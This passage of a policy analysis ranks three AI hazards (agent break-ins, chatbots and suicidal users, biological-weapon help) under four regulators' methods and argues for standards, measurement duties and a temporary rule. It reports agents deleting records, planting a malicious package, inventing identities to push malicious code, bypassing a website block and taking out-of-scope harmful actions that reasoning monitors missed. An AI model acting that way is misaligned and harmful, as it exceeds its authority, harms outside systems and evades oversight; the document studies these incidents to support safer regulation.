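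### The case of companion chatbots

During the Commission's review, one national government asked whether self-help chatbots should count as high-risk, and several respondents to the consultation asked the same about AI companions. The Commission answered that medical device law covers chatbots with a medical purpose and that the Act's existing bans may cover the most harmful of the rest. Users also have a right to know that they are talking to a machine. The Commission found that most self-help chatbots don't fit any use on the Act's high-risk list, and chose to monitor them.

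Supporters of waiting could defend this decision by pointing out that OpenAI's count of users in crisis doesn't show how many of them the chatbot made worse. Some people may be better off having a chatbot to talk to. As with prescription chatbots, strict rules could also push users towards general chatbots with fewer safeguards.

The Commission's plan has a problem that follows from Casper and colleagues' argument. Monitoring needs data, but the companies that hold the conversations have little reason to publish what they find in them. The high-risk rules, which include duties to monitor products and report serious incidents, don't start until December 2027, and even then they won't cover most companion chatbots. The Commission doesn't have to review the eight areas until August 2028.

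There is a convincing case for waiting to apply the high-risk label, because it combines record-keeping with requirements on design, data and human oversight, and the Commission can't apply only the part that produces evidence. But the lack of proof is a poor reason to leave companies without any reporting duty. A narrower law could require the largest companion services to report how many people use them, how often conversations show signs of a crisis and how the service responds. Companies could report only totals, so regulators would never see private conversations.

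The law could also require companies to run comparisons, since totals wouldn't prove cause. Suppose a service with two million users gives a randomly chosen half of them a version that suggests a break after an hour. If 500 people in that half show signs of a crisis, compared with 700 in the other half, the difference is far too large to be chance. The Commission would then have evidence that long sessions add to the risk, which is the kind of proof Casado asks for. It would also have a tested measure to put in a standard.

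## Three AI hazards put through the four agencies' methods

Two agencies can agree on the facts about an AI hazard and still rank it differently, because the methods for vehicles, medical devices, chemicals and software flaws use different criteria. Three hazards show how much the ranking depends on the method: an AI agent that enters outside computer systems while doing a task, a chatbot that worsens a suicidal user's crisis, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

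### The evidence on each hazard

Agents have broken into real systems several times, but the known damage is limited. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, a Claude model downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

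AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. One agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site blocked its request.

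The rate of such events depends almost entirely on what the searchers count. TechSpot gives the exact size of Anthropic's first search, which a much wider one followed:

| What the searchers looked through | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 122 runs of AISI's test | 10 | 8,200 |
| 141,006 of Anthropic's cybersecurity test runs | 6 | 4.3 |
| 481 million Anthropic records of many kinds | 7 | 0.0015 |

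The last two rows cover mostly the same events, yet their rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. None of the rates applies to ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. Agents also overstep outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the independent AI evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection, so a high grade doesn't necessarily mean much damage.

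The harm chatbots can do is clearly severe, but its rate is unclear. In 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI's estimate that 500,000 people a week show signs of a mental health crisis implies about 700 million users. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 63,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Raising that rate by 1% would cause about 630 more deaths a year, and lowering it by 1% would prevent as many. Individual cases can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the rate.

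Nobody has recorded a biological attack that depended on an AI model. The trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models, although the best models now outscore experts on written biology questions. Righetti's reviewers thought future models could raise the annual chance of a deliberately caused epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. Even the higher figure is a small probability, but the harm would be far larger than anything in the other two cases.

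### The four rankings

For the vehicle matrix, the table uses the invented cut-off from the steering example, so a hazard moves above the lowest frequency level at one failure per 100,000. The chemical scores are also illustrative. The last column lists the judgements each method leaves to staff.

| Method | Agent break-ins | Suicidal users | Biological weapons | Judgements the method doesn't settle |
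|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle matrix | Joint 1st, red: repeated, and could kill if the system belonged to a hospital | Joint 1st, red: can kill, and has reported cases | 3rd, yellow: could kill many, but has never happened | What to divide by; whether to score the damage done or the damage possible |
| Device default | 3rd: known controls could probably earn a lower class | Joint 1st: needs trials with patients | Joint 1st: nobody can safely test the whole chain | How much proof is enough; whether to cover non-medical products |
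| Chemical score | 3rd: 6 points (hazard 2, exposure 3, persistence 1) | 2nd: 7 points (3, 3, 1) | 1st: 9 points (3, 3, 3) | Who counts as exposed; what persistence means for software |
| Exploitation | 1st: confirmed, and a fix exists | 2nd: reported, but the cause is disputed | 3rd: no known use | Whether an accident counts as exploitation; who confirms it |

**Vehicle matrix.** NHTSA would treat steering that locked in a car park as potentially fatal because the same fault could occur on a motorway. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes a company's records could delete a hospital's, so break-ins belong at severity level 5. If staff scored only the damage so far, break-ins would drop to level 1 and probably be rated green, below biological weapons.

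The choice of denominator can also change a hazard's colour. Break-ins are red at the narrower search's rate of 4.3 per 100,000, but yellow and tied with biological weapons at the wider search's rate of 0.0015. The narrower search is the better choice because it covered tests in which the model might have had internet access, whereas a first scan of the wider search's 481 million records flagged only 9.2 million for signs of such access. For chatbots, a red rating would take more than 7,000 cases if staff divided by all of ChatGPT's users, but only six if they divided by the 500,000 in crisis. The table uses the smaller group because a chatbot can worsen a crisis only for users who are already in one.

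**Device default.** FDA's actual rules would cover these hazards only in a chatbot sold as a treatment. If an AI regulator put every product without a precedent in the highest class, as FDA does by default with devices, all three hazards would start there, and their order would depend on how easily a maker could get its product moved to a lower class. Biological weapons rise from last to joint first because the maker has to prove safety, and the lack of past attacks is little proof of it. Break-ins fall to third because a maker can demonstrate the main control, which is cutting test environments off from the internet. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off as intended.

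FDA's newer idea of ranking by autonomy would move biological weapons back down the ranking, because a model that answers a biology question only informs a person. That is the lowest level on the scale, however dangerous the answer.

**Chemical score.** All three hazards meet the EPA's legal test, which requires only that a substance may present an unreasonable risk. The older points system gives them different scores. Break-ins get 2 for hazard because the known harm is to data, and all three get 3 for exposure because the models involved are widely used. If exposure meant the number of people trying to make a weapon, biological weapons would get 1 for exposure and tie with chatbots at 7.

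The closest software equivalent of persistence is whether the maker can withdraw the product. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers within days, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, and this puts biological weapons alone at the top. An agent or companion chatbot built on an open-weight model would also deserve a 3, which would narrow the gap.

**Exploitation.** Break-ins move from last to first and biological weapons from first to last, because this method does not count what might happen. CISA's list also concerns attackers, so staff would have to decide whether it should cover an agent that attacked a real company without being told to, or a chatbot conversation with no attacker.

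Chatbots come first or second under every method because they combine possible deaths with many users, so they are a safe choice for early staff time. But a high ranking doesn't mean an agency knows enough to write a standard for them. To determine that, the agency has to assess how useful further evidence would be.

### What a test is worth

The *value of information* is how much knowing something before a decision lowers the expected cost of that decision. In an example with invented figures, a hazard has a 10% chance of costing 100 and otherwise costs nothing. A standard that prevents the whole loss costs 20.

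Without more data, the agency has two choices:

- Wait: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- Adopt the standard: 20

Waiting is cheaper. If a perfect test could reveal in advance whether the loss will occur, the agency would adopt the standard only in the 10% of cases where it will, so the expected cost would be 0.1 × 20 = 2. The test lowers the expected cost from 10 to 2, so it is worth up to 8. A test that costs 9 isn't worth buying, even though it would remove all uncertainty about the loss.

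Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test catches only 80% of real hazards and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. The agency would then expect to pay:

- 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 for hazards it catches
- 0.02 × 100 = 2 for hazards it misses
- 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 for needless standards

The total is 5.4, so this test is worth up to 4.6.

A test is worth little if its result is unlikely to change the decision. If the standard cost 1 instead of 20, the agency should adopt it at once. Even a perfect test could save no more than 0.9, which is the standard's cost of 1 times the 90% chance that it isn't needed.

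### Irreversible harm and slow tests

The loss of 100 is for a case where the agency can step in after the first harm and limit the damage. Suppose instead that nobody can stop the harm once it starts, and the loss is 500. The expected loss from waiting is then 50, so the agency should adopt the standard, which costs 20, if it can't get more data. A perfect, immediate test would also be worth more, up to 18.

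But a test may take years. In the next table, half of any loss occurs before the test result arrives, and a standard in force for half the time costs 10.

| Course | Expected cost if the loss is 100 | Expected cost if the loss is 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, with no test | 10 | 50 |
| Permanent standard now | 20 | 20 |
| Immediate perfect test, then decide | 2 | 2 |
| Slow perfect test, no standard meanwhile | 6 | 26 |
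| Slow perfect test, temporary standard meanwhile | 11 | 11 |

With the smaller loss, the slow test is still worth up to 4, and the agency should wait for the result before adopting a standard. With the larger loss, the cheapest option is to adopt a temporary standard, run the test, and lift the standard if the hazard turns out to be harmless.

This assumes the agency is willing to lift the standard. Officials may defend a rule they wrote, and companies that have already paid to comply may want their competitors to pay too. If the standard would in practice be permanent, its cost is 20, which is still less than the cost of waiting for the result without a standard.

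Even when a harm is irreversible, the agency would need some evidence that it is likely enough to justify a precaution, since anyone can describe a catastrophe that would follow from a new product. If the chance of the 500 loss were 1% instead of 10%, the temporary standard would cost 10.1, compared with 5 for waiting with no test and 2.6 for waiting for the slow test.

### Agent break-ins: a standard now

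A standard for break-ins is justified now because the main controls are known and fairly cheap, so a more exact estimate of how often break-ins happen would be unlikely to change the decision. According to Forlini, OpenAI has already blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its own tests. A standard would extend such measures to developers that haven't adopted them. It could also require instructions to state which systems an agent may touch, which none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents did.

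Regulators also have a test to start from. Anthropic built an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope, to see whether a model would go outside it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did something similar about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their results may not carry over to real systems.

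One objection is that the harm doesn't yet justify a rule. Common Dreams quotes two experts who call the Hugging Face breach "not as severe as a plane crash", though serious and costly. They want a federal body with the power to investigate such incidents, because no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) also calls for the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Investigators may well find causes that an early standard misses, but limits on internet access would probably still be justified because they reduce the damage whatever the cause.

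Another objection is that the courts can deal with break-ins by AI agents. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley favours liability: "if you break it, you pay for it." An advocacy group has also sued for an injunction to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without permission, a case that OpenAI calls meritless. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the June breach internally by 12 August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tips, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. A standard could set a deadline for telling the owner and require the company to reach someone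 who can act.

The strongest objection is that a complete ban on internet access could keep tests from revealing dangerous abilities. AISI allowed access so that its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. The standard should therefore let testers open a connection if they justify it and watch the run live. It shouldn't prescribe one kind of monitor, since any one kind can miss an incident. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described the environment as a simulation.

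### Suicidal users: mandatory measurement

The missing evidence on chatbots could change the decision in either direction. Companies could collect much of it within months, using the same totals and randomised comparisons as for companion chatbots. A regulator can justify limiting long sessions if they turn out to make crises worse, but the same limit could lead to more deaths if the chatbot prevents more crises than it causes.

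A suicide is irreversible for the victim and the family, but the wider harm is easier to stop than an epidemic because a company can change its chatbot for every user within days. For the population as a whole, the hazard is therefore closer to the left-hand column of the table, where regulators lose least by testing first.

Bereaved parents could reasonably object that people may die while companies collect data. That is a good argument for immediately adopting the cheapest safeguards, such as a clear route to emergency help. But their effects still need to be measured, because poorly designed ones could drive users to products with no safeguards.

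Companies would object that the figures could help people sue them. A legal duty to measure, with common definitions and outside audits, would at least be fairer to the companies that look hardest for problems. The duty should also come with a date by which the regulator must decide on a standard, because otherwise measurement could be used to postpone one indefinitely.

### Biological weapons: a temporary standard

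Of the three hazards, biological weapons have the least evidence of past harm. The case for acting before that evidence exists is still strongest here, because an epidemic can't be undone and tests of whether models help people in a laboratory are slow. Developers have released more capable models since the novices' trial.

If Righetti's reviewers are right that AI adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, and an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the extra expected loss is roughly $5 billion a year. A rule that prevented a tenth of that loss would be worth $500 million a year. The trial suggests that the reviewers' figure is too high, but even if it is ten times too high, the rule would be worth $50 million a year. Compulsory tests for the few most capable models might well cost less than that. Filters that also block students and researchers might cost more, so the rule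 should cover only detailed help with making dangerous pathogens.

Such a rule could require developers to test their most capable models before release, keep safeguards on those that exceed a danger threshold, and repeat the laboratory trials as models improve. It could expire after two years unless the results support it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already provides some of the groundwork, with risk tiers for biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

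Critics can fairly say that the best experiment so far gives little support for any rule, and that the $5 billion figure depends on a series of guesses. The expiry date limits the harm from being wrong but doesn't remove it, since two years of blocked research can't be recovered either. The rule could also fail to stop attackers, who could use a foreign model or an open-weight one that people have already downloaded.

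### What can be left to watching

Regulators can't rely on monitoring alone for any of the three hazards, but it is enough for parts of them. Models no more capable than those in the novices' trial don't need a new biology rule unless a later trial finds that people have learned to get more out of them. The agents that wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki did much less damage than those that broke into companies, so a rule aimed at such posting can wait.

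The objection to watching is that small events may share a cause with serious ones. That makes it important to count them, but present laws mostly don't require this. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki case falls outside the security breaches and serious harm that the EU's code of practice tells companies to report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far wouldn't cover such events either. The reporting framework OpenAI has promised would be voluntary.
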